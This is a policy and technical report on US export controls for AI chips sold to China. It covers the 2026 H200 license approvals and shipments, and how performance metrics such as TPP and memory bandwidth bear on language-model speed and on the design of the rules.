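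Both comparisons are accurate, and the dispute is largely about which one matters. The H200 has 3.5 times the TPP and three times the memory bandwidth of the weakest Huawei Ascend 910B, so in early 2026 it was a large improvement for Chinese companies over that chip. If Huawei can make its planned 960DT in quantity, a fixed limit on what Americans may sell would withhold less from Chinese buyers, because the 960DT's memory bandwidth would be well above the ceiling.

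A week after the rule, Mast's committee advanced a House bill, the AI Overwatch Act. Mast did not try to abolish the policy. The bill would write the rule's security requirements into law, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), and give Congress a chance to block sales. White House adviser David Sacks endorsed a post saying that the bill would tie the president's hands.

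Another objection concerns how BIS used its discretion, since the strictness of case-by-case review depends on the officials who carry it out. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

### What BIS approved

Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the licensing records public on November 19, 2026. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) dates the approvals to December 2025 through May 2026.

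The approvals covered the H200 and the MI325X. Depending on the mix, the approved chips have a combined TPP of 14 to 18 billion, roughly 18 to 23 times what the diffusion framework would have allocated to a middle-tier country over three years. The 50 percent cap permits these sales only if American customers have received about 1.8 million chips of the same models. Approving all the applications would have required 6.9 million.

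EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists many of the approvals by buyer. Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD could sell 75,000 each to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. DiDi and Kuaishou were also approved for 75,000 each, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. The figure of 75,000 recurs so often that BIS was probably limiting how many chips each supplier could sell to each buyer, though the published rule contains no such limit.

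Chris McGuire, a former US official, found it "astonishing" that more than 30 percent of the chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The figures for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD add up to 31 percent. But Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which quotes McGuire, notes that the Pentagon listed some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licenses. The analyst Stacy Rasgon drew the opposite conclusion from the same records because BIS had approved only about one chip in four.

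### What reached China

The BIS tables, dated May 11, list every approved license as "Approved, not shipped". In mid-July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

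By then the main obstacle was China's import policy. China was admitting the chips under its own import licenses, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of the chips the US allowed each company had to stay outside the mainland. The US rule offers case-by-case review only for end users in China and Macau. Hong Kong meets both governments' conditions because it is outside the mainland but US export rules treat it as part of China. In November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

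Nvidia's sales figures are hard to reconcile with the estimate of 600,000 chips. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed H100 and H200 family chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. That would be $4,000 per chip, a third of the average price of the much weaker H20. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stored chips as sales, or the estimate is too high.

On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. According to AsiaOne, she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The American licenses had not been enough to open the Chinese market, much as with the H20 a year earlier.

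The ceilings appear to have stayed the same. When the records came out, the Commerce Department said that its H200 licensing was still based on the January rule, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). BIS had issued another rule three days earlier, but according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), that rule concerned sales to data centers abroad and added license requirements for five more countries. It was aimed at Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips outside China, which they can do without importing any.

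## Which limits reduce what a chip can do for AI?

In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) looked for the best chip a designer could legally build. Their paper, from a leading computer architecture conference, was the first to study how the export limits affect chip design and language model speed. They identified which parts of a design the rules constrain, then modeled a wide range of compliant designs.

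The optimized designs were up to 4 percent faster than a restricted chip in prefill and 27 percent faster in decode. A company could therefore obey the limits and still sell China a chip that ran language models faster than one the limits kept out. The larger gain in decode fits what the rules measured. When a rule caps arithmetic, a designer can speed up prefill only by keeping the arithmetic units busier, but decode can also gain from faster memory, which the 2022 and 2023 rules did not limit.

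### How well does TPP predict speed?

Designs with the same TPP can run the same model at different speeds. Ning and Wentzlaff found that, among modeled designs, combining architectural limits with theoretical computing performance made the distribution of speeds up to 42.4 times narrower. TPP is an imperfect measure of speed for real chips too. The next table uses the roofline formula to calculate upper bounds on their speed when running a model with 30 billion parameters, stored in 8 bits, for a single user.

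| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Prefill (tokens per second) | Decode (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L20 | 1,912 | 864 | 3,980 | 29 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 4,930 | 133 |
| H100 | 15,840 | 3,350 | 33,000 | 112 |
| H200 | 15,840 | 4,800 | 33,000 | 160 |

TPP ranks the chips correctly for prefill but is nearly useless for predicting decode speed. The H20 decodes 4.6 times as fast as the L20 with only 24 percent more TPP, and it also decodes faster than the H100, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP.

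Ning and Wentzlaff also proposed replacing the data-center test, which depends on how the maker markets a chip, with a test based on architectural features. Regulators could specify features that suit a gaming card but inherently limit its AI performance, so a buyer would gain little by putting such cards into servers. Memory bandwidth alone may not separate gaming cards from data-center chips, because Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has a bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes a second, above the April 2025 limit of 1,400.

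*Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints* (2025), Ning's doctoral thesis, calls the current rules counterintuitive for chip architects. Engineers normally try to get the most performance from the least area and power, but the density limit gives them a reason to use more area.

Die area is also a poor guide to memory bandwidth. According to *RPU* (2026), each HBM stack needs a dense row of connections along the edge of the die, so bandwidth grows with the perimeter. A square die of 800 square millimeters has a perimeter of 113 millimeters. Four square dies of 200 square millimeters each have the same total area but a combined perimeter of 226 millimeters. Splitting the die this way keeps the same performance density and doubles the edge available for memory, minus the edge the dies need to communicate with each other.

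### Memory bandwidth, capacity and links

*MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool for modeling AI systems, raises one chip specification at a time by 10 percent and calculates the effect. When Llama-3 8B, a small language model, served one user on one chip, 10 percent more memory bandwidth cut the time per token by 8.8 percent, while 10 percent more peak arithmetic speed had no effect. The cut would have been 9.1 percent if the chip spent all its time reading memory, so hardly anything else affects speed in this case.

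The tool can also work backward from a target. To generate a token every 50 milliseconds, a 70-billion-parameter model stored in 16 bits needs:

140 gigabytes ÷ 0.05 seconds = 2,800 gigabytes a second

Two chips just under the April 2025 limit could together supply almost exactly this much memory bandwidth if the weights were split between them and communication between them took no time. Limiting each chip's memory bandwidth therefore makes the service more expensive but does not rule it out.

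The extra cost depends partly on delays between chips. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study of theoretical limits from Nvidia's research group, found that fast memory is worth having only if these delays are around one microsecond. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) reports measured delays of 5 to 20 microseconds for H100s. If a model has 60 layers and its chips exchange results twice in each, the delays add 0.6 to 2.4 milliseconds per token. Even with infinitely fast memory, one user would get at most about 1,670 tokens a second with 5-microsecond delays, or 420 with 20-microsecond delays.

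At a target of 20 tokens a second, however, each token can take 50 milliseconds, so a delay of 2.4 milliseconds is a minor loss. A company can combine weak chips for an ordinary chatbot much more easily than for a service that sells very fast answers. None of the US thresholds has limited this delay.

None of the rules has limited memory capacity, although the January 2026 rule requires applicants to declare it. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) ranks capacity with arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth as one of three factors that determine serving speed, because a chip can use its full bandwidth only if its working data fits in its own memory. Suppose a model's weights take up 100 gigabytes, and a chip can hold 90 gigabytes in its memory and read them at 4,000 gigabytes a second. Reading those 90 gigabytes takes 22.5 milliseconds, but fetching the other 10 from the server at 64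 gigabytes a second takes 156 milliseconds.

When a model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, buyers usually spread it over more chips. *FLINT* (2026) studies the added delay by comparing the smallest group of chips that can hold a model with a hypothetical chip that always has enough memory. In mixture-of-experts models, much of this delay arises because some experts receive more tokens than others, and the chips with less work have to wait for the rest.

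*FLINT* proposes storing the weights in high-bandwidth flash, a faster form of the memory used in solid-state drives. Flash isn't DRAM, so its bandwidth apparently wouldn't count toward the January 2026 ceiling.

These studies concern inference. Tithi, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied very large models, varying arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the network together, along with the ways of dividing a model among chips. They found that a network connecting every machine at the same high bandwidth greatly improved performance and scalability. Such a network is more a feature of the data center than of the chip, so a limit on chips can restrict it only indirectly.

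### Peak speed and achieved speed

All the US thresholds use theoretical peak rates. The table compares Nvidia's specifications for the H100 with measured rates from *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference*. The measured arithmetic rate is the product of 132 processing units, 1.83 billion cycles a second and 5,327 operations per unit per cycle.

| H100 | Specification | Measured | Share |
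|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 | 1,287 | 65% |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 3.13 | 93% |
| NVLink, one direction (GB/s) | 450 | 396 | 88% |

The memory figure is the most reliable of the three. The newer GB300 again reached about 93 percent of its specified memory bandwidth, or 7.4 of 8 terabytes a second. A limit on memory bandwidth therefore restricts performance that buyers actually get, whereas their chips may run far below the arithmetic rate that other limits restrict.

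The shortfall is greatest in single-user decode, which performs only one or two operations per byte, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. An H100 then carries out 3.4 to 6.7 trillion operations a second, less than 1 percent of its 16-bit peak. To slow this work, a limit on arithmetic would have to be below:

6.7 × 16 = 107 TPP

That is a fifteenth of the lowest TPP in 3A090. A realistic figure would be higher, because operators serve many users at once to make better use of the arithmetic units. But according to the survey, an H100 needs about 295 operations per byte to keep those units busy, up from about 156 for an A100.

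Regulators could instead limit measured speed on a standard task. Peak figures exaggerate what a chip can do, and some chips come closer to their peak than others. In the serving tests on DeepSeek's models, H20s came much closer to theirs in prefill than H100s did. But measured speed depends on software. A manufacturer could pass the test with badly tuned software, and the buyer could improve it after the sale, whereas peak figures do not change after export.

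### When numbers get shorter

Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, a limit of 4,800 allows 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits but 1,200 trillion at 4 bits. If a model works as well with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, its developer gets twice as much useful work from the same TPP. DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8 bits, so it got more out of its chips than BIS could have assumed in 2022.

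A memory bandwidth limit also restricts a chip less when a model is stored in fewer bits. The same H20 can generate at most 29 tokens a second for one user from a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter, 57 at 8 bits and 114 at 4 bits.

Counting operations without regard to the length of the numbers would be worse. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) criticizes "Huang's law", Nvidia's account of its own progress, for this reason. Nvidia's account compares 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second on a chip from 2016 with 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, including the speedup from sparsity, on one from 2024, a thousandfold gain. TPP, which excludes that speedup, rises from 304 to 40,000, a factor of about 130. The paper also points out that numbers can't keep getting shorter, because a 4-bit number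 has only 16 possible values and some calculations need far more precision.

*The Case for Fine-Grained Tracking of Compute for AI*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar complaint about counting operations. The word "operation" once implied a 64-bit calculation under a common standard, but chipmakers now also use it for much less precise ones. TPP adjusts for the bit length of the numbers but not for how useful the result is.

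The correction also depends on advertised rates. Nvidia advertises a rate for the B300 that is three times as high at 4 bits as at 8, which raises the chip's score by 50 percent. The GB300 uses the same processor, and *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* reports measured rates for it of 29,061 operations per unit per cycle at 4 bits and 15,971 at 8, a ratio of 1.82. At those rates, the 4-bit score would be 9 percent lower than the 8-bit score.

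The B30A exceeds the January 2026 ceiling only at its advertised 4-bit rate. BIS had some reason to count that rate, because better software might bring the measured rate closer to it. But Chinese buyers might never have reached it in practice.

### Prefill on one chip, decode on another

A data center can run prefill on one group of chips, send the key-value cache over the network, and run decode on another group. Each chip then needs to be good at only one of the two tasks.

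Suppose a company has H20s and a second type of chip with the H100's arithmetic speed and memory capacity but only the L20's memory bandwidth. It runs the 70-billion-parameter model in 8 bits, with a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500. The second chip processes the prompt in 0.7 seconds. At 0.164 megabytes per token, the cache is 1.6 gigabytes and takes 0.03 seconds to send to the H20 at 50 gigabytes a second. The H20 then generates the answer in 8.8 seconds. The total is about 9.5 seconds, compared with 11.2 on an H100 alone.

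The arithmetic chip is idle for most of that time, so it could supply about twelve H20s that each serve one user. If each H20 serves 15 users at once, which nearly fills its memory, it finishes about 1.3 requests a second. The company then needs roughly nine arithmetic chips for every ten H20s.

Splitting the work this way especially weakens AND tests. A rule that restricted only chips with both fast arithmetic and fast memory would let this company import both types of chip, while an OR test would restrict both. Splitting the work also makes a small supply of restricted chips more useful, because a buyer can reserve them for prefill and use chips that are legal to import for decode.

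Chipmakers and operators already divide work between different kinds of chips, as the *MegaScale-Infer* experiments did with H20s and L40S chips. NVIDIA now combines its Rubin processors, which handle prefill and the attention part of decode, with a rack of 256 Groq 3 chips that handle the rest of decode, including the experts. The rack's on-chip SRAM has a bandwidth of 40,000 terabytes a second, or about 156 per chip. Each chip therefore has 24 times the bandwidth of the January 2026 ceiling on memory bandwidth, which doesn't count SRAM. A Groq chip holds only half a gigabyte, so it would be of little use alone, but here the Rubin processors provide the large memory.

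### Two measures of one gap

Del Sozzo and colleagues analyzed 102 Nvidia data-center chips released between the mid-2000s and 2025. None from before 2019 reached the thresholds they examined, while most from 2020 onward did. They also compared the highest TPP available in the United States with the highest that Nvidia could export. The gap was 23.6-fold when the H20 was the best exportable chip, and the decision to allow the H200 reduced it to 3.54-fold.

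By memory bandwidth, the gap is much smaller. The table also gives the 8-bit gap, which leaves out the B300's advertised 4-bit speed.

| B300 compared with | TPP | 8-bit score | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 23.6 times | 15.2 times | 2.0 times |
| H200 | 3.54 times | 2.3 times | 1.67 times |

Allowing the H200 was therefore a very large concession for training and prefill but a small one for single-user decode. It also lowered the price per unit of TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 offered 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 but only 2.57 times as much as the H200.

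The choice of measure also affects estimates of national computing power. David Feith, testifying in favor of strict controls in June 2026, cited 2026 production figures of about 6.89 million "B300-equivalent" chips, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei. A million H20s equal about 42,000 B300s by TPP but 500,000 by memory bandwidth, so a count based on TPP alone understates what a stock of H20s can do, though Huawei would remain far behind by any plausible measure.

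### Would more limits help?

Supporters of tighter controls can point to the A800 and the H20, which Nvidia designed around the limits in force at the time. Ning and Wentzlaff's results support adding parameters to the rules, since combined metrics predicted speed much better than arithmetic performance did. Critics usually object that each new parameter brings more harmless products under the rules.

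In CNAS's *America's Commercial Sanctions on China Could Get Much Worse*, published before the 2023 revision, Bill Drexel expected the United States to consider limiting computing power alone, which would be simpler than balancing it with interconnect bandwidth. The drawback was that this could also restrict gaming processors, a market worth $40 billion the year before. BIS did drop the interconnect limit, and the RTX 4090, a gaming processor, came under the rules.

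Adding a limit can bring more chips under a rule when meeting any one limit is enough to require a license. If a chip must meet every limit, adding another can only reduce the number restricted. For example, if BIS kept its TPP limit of 4,800 and also restricted any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, the H20 would need a license but the L20 would not. A server processor with fast memory but a low TPP would not need one either.

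This would still not cover a chip with a TPP of 1,599 and the H20's memory, which would generate text for one user as fast as an H20 does. The chip would be slower than an H20 only above about 25 simultaneous users, when it reached its arithmetic limit. A limit based only on memory bandwidth would cover the chip, but would also restrict some processors that have little to do with AI.

Industry's complaint about paperwork is stronger. CSET's *A Growing Yard* found that the existing thresholds could apply to central processing units, whose makers seldom publish the figures needed to calculate TPP. CSET had analyzed over 100 chips for its explainer on the 2023 rule, and the total later passed 900. Most of the classification work falls on companies that only want to show their products are exempt.

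Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's New AI Accelerator Export Rules* argues that the January 2026 policy hurts smaller manufacturers and benefits Nvidia and AMD. One reason is the laboratory tests, because foreign-made chips would presumably incur the 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States for testing (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*). Start-ups also can't spread the cost of preparing an application over tens of thousands of chips, as a large company can.

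Advocates of controls could reply that a memory limit need not add much work, because the maker already knows the figure and usually prints it on the data sheet. Objective features could save effort if they replaced arguments about whether a company markets a chip for data centers. The tests and sales conditions of 2026 come more from the decision to permit exports case by case than from the number of parameters.

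Any fixed limit also becomes outdated as chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.29 to 3.41 years to double. To stay the same distance behind the best chips, BIS would have to double a limit on arithmetic speed about every 17 months but a memory limit only about every 40, which makes memory bandwidth easier to regulate. Changing any limit may also require diplomacy, since CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* notes that getting allies to adopt similar controls took a major effort.

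Some supporters of the limits oppose any increase because they want the American lead in computing power to grow. The Institute for Progress argues that withholding chips such as the B30A is the best short-term way to maximize that lead. It expects American sales to have little effect on how far Chinese chipmakers can expand, so it sees little benefit in selling to their customers.

Steinfeld (2025), in *Chips, China, and Choke Points*, warns by contrast that US controls and subsidies could devastate the American chip industry and undermine the security goals behind them. Del Sozzo and colleagues add that Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery did not stop rival industries from developing in the United States and continental Europe. But they also cite estimates that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and will fall to 2.2 percent in 2027. Even if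 the chip controls fail over decades, they could still matter during the few years in which China cannot make enough chips.

Any hardware limit, however many parameters it has, becomes less effective as software improves, because developers who need less computing power for the same result can eventually use weaker chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes building enforcement devices into chips, accepts this but argues that whoever has more computing power benefits from the same improvements and stays ahead. It describes technical thresholds as "always imperfect, but still feasible" and cites 3A090 as a working example. The argument is convincing if the goal is to preserve a lead, but not if the goal is to keep a particular capability out of China.

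The Institute for Security and Technology expects the effectiveness of the 2026 conditions to depend more on whether anyone can audit them once the chips are in China than on how strict they are on paper. This favors limits on the hardware itself, such as slow memory, because they stay with the chip after export, while a limit on who uses an H200 in Shanghai would require repeated inspections.
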